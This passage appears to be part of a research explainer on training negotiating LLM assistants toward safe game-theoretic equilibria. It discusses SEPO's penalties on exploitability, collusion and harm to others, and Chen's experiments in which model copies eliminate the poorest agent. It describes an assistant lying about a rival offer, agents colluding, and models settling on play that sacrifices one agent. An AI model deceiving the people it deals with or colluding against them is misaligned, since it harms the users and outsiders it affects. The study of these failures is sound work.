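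The algorithms people use may also avoid the worst CCEs. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that, in two-player games, a broad class of low-regret methods eventually stops playing strictly dominated responses. Their result describes the long-run limit and gives no rate, so it is compatible with the slow elimination that concerns Wang and colleagues.

### Payoffs that misstate what people want

Suppose annotators for user 1 see only the final agreement, and assistant 1 got its 0.9 in IC by lying about a rival offer. If the user had known about the lie, the deal would have been worth 0.5 to them. IC is an equilibrium according to the labels, but the user would want assistant 1 to concede and get 0.6, so its true gain from deviating is 0.1.

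If the learned payoff of every outcome is within e of the correct payoff, a player's true gain exceeds the measured gain by at most 2e. Small payoff errors are therefore tolerable, but for the lie e is 0.4, so the bound allows a gain of 0.8. Fixing this would require annotators to see the conversation, because solving the game more accurately or collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

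### Two experiments with language-model agents

Arumugam and colleagues built several of these concerns into training. Their method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), maximises

$$u-\lambda_e e-\lambda_c c-\lambda_x x,$$

where u is the agent's own payoff, e is the advantage that a fixed pool of exploiting opponents gets over it, c is how often it colludes with a willing partner and x is the harm to others. The weights λ vary by game. The quantity e is easier to keep low than a true exploitability gap, because it covers only the opponents in the pool.

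They trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, first on about 32,000 demonstration games and then with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, auctions, two negotiation games and Kuhn poker (which uses three cards), with 20 episodes against each opponent. Each cell below gives results for the base model, the model trained only on demonstrations and the fully trained model, in that order, and lower is better. The Gemma results come from the best checkpoint rather than the last.

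| Game and model | Exploiters' advantage, e | Harm to others, x |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | 5.00 → 3.13 → 1.25 | 0.15 → 0.28 → 0.26 |
| Auction, Gemma | 0.15 → 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.38 → 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.04 → 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.49 → 0.34 → 0.26 |
| Negotiation (several items), Gemma | 0.06 → 6.03 → 0.14 | 0.70 → 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Negotiation (one item), Qwen | 1.50 → 2.00 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.57 → 0.60 |

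The two measures often moved in opposite directions. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen became much harder to exploit while its harm to others rose. In the auction, the reverse happened. Demonstrations of cooperative play made Gemma far easier to exploit in negotiation, and reinforcement learning reversed most of that change. In poker, Qwen's e fell to zero at step 75, then rose to 0.85 by the end of training, above the base model's 0.71.

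It is unclear whether the penalties caused the improvements. In the published algorithm, every sampled game in a group receives the same penalty, and the update then subtracts the group's average reward, so the penalty cancels. Arumugam and colleagues describe this problem and state that they compute e separately for each sampled game, which would preserve the exploitation penalty. But a collusion or harm penalty shared by the group would still have no effect. The main comparison also lacks a model trained by reinforcement learning on payoff alone, and it does not report a separate collusion rate.

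Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, kept the models fixed and changed the rules of a game they played. Three agents, all copies of one model, hold a total of 12 units of resources and must together contribute enough to reach a threshold within three rounds. If they are still short after the third round, all three are eliminated. The rules differ in which agents they eliminate after an earlier failed round. Chen tested five rules on seven models with 228 combinations of resources and threshold, for a total of 33,924 games. The table lists the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

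| Who goes after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Across the seven models, the difference between the best and worst rule ranged from 22 to 58 percentage points, and no rule was safest for all of them.

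The rule against the poorest shows how an equilibrium can harm a player in the game. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10. The two richer agents can reach 10 without the third. But if everyone contributes nothing in the first round, the rule removes the poorest agent, and the other two can then contribute enough. Chen describes this sacrifice as stable play, so a test for profitable deviations would not flag it. For each rule, Chen also simulated cooperative agents that play the equilibrium with the most survivors, apart from occasional random mistakes. Under the rule against the poorest, all seven models lost more agents than this reference, by 11 to 67 points. The models did not reach this safer equilibrium, although Chen did not test whether their actual play was an equilibrium.

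Chen also tested GPT-5.1 without the sentence that identified the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated. In one-round games, the poorest agent's elimination rate fell from 81 to 22 per cent. Chen attributes the fall to no longer naming a target, since the payoffs stayed the same, but it is more likely that the agents couldn't plan around a rule they didn't know. The evidence for this is that a neutrally worded version with the same information left the rate at 84 per cent in three-round games. Without the sentence, the three-round rate was 65 per cent, as agents worked out the rule from the first elimination.

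### Other targets

Cai and colleagues review methods that aim directly for a good outcome. Some maximise the users' total payoff. Others maximise Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, which penalises leaving anyone with very little. Leximin makes the worst-off user as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. In the negotiation, all three select mutual concession, but with other payoffs they can select different outcomes. If IC were worth 1 to user 1 and 0.25 to user 2, maximising the total would select IC over CC, while Nash welfare and leximin would still select CC.

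The table compares policies in the original negotiation. A negative entry means that deviating would cost the assistant something.

| Policy | Total payoff | Worst-off user | Most one assistant can gain | Average gain if both switch to CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.24 |
| IC | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Coin flip between IC and CI | 1.10 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
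| CCE with the highest total | 1.125 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.04 |
| IC, CI and CC a third each | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CC | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

CC has the highest total welfare and treats the users equally, but one-sided training would undo it fastest, which neither welfare column shows. The gap column does not distinguish the symmetric Nash equilibrium from a CCE that gives both users payoffs over 50 per cent higher.

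The targets also differ in what a developer must know. Checking equilibrium conditions requires only each player's own payoff differences, up to scale. Adding up payoffs requires a common scale for all users, and ordinary preference labels don't provide one, because a user whose annotators answer more consistently appears to have more at stake. Nash welfare doesn't require a common scale, but it does require a zero point for each user, such as the user's payoff if talks fail. To apply leximin, a developer must know which user is worse off, and separate labels for each user don't show this. Cai and colleagues add that results depend heavily on the welfare function chosen, and that people may misreport their preferences to influence the model. They argue for fair procedures, such as voting and public participation, alongside any formula.

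When the game is small enough to list every outcome, a developer can combine several of these aims in one linear program. It can maximise the total payoff, or the payoff of the worst-off user, while capping the harm to outsiders, the gain to any single deviator and the average gain to any group. Solving it for several values of the single-deviator cap shows how much a stricter stability requirement lowers the achievable payoff. In the negotiation, the highest total with no profitable deviation is 1.125, and letting each assistant gain up to 0.1 by deviating raises it only to 1.15. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change raises the total from 0.4 to 1.0.
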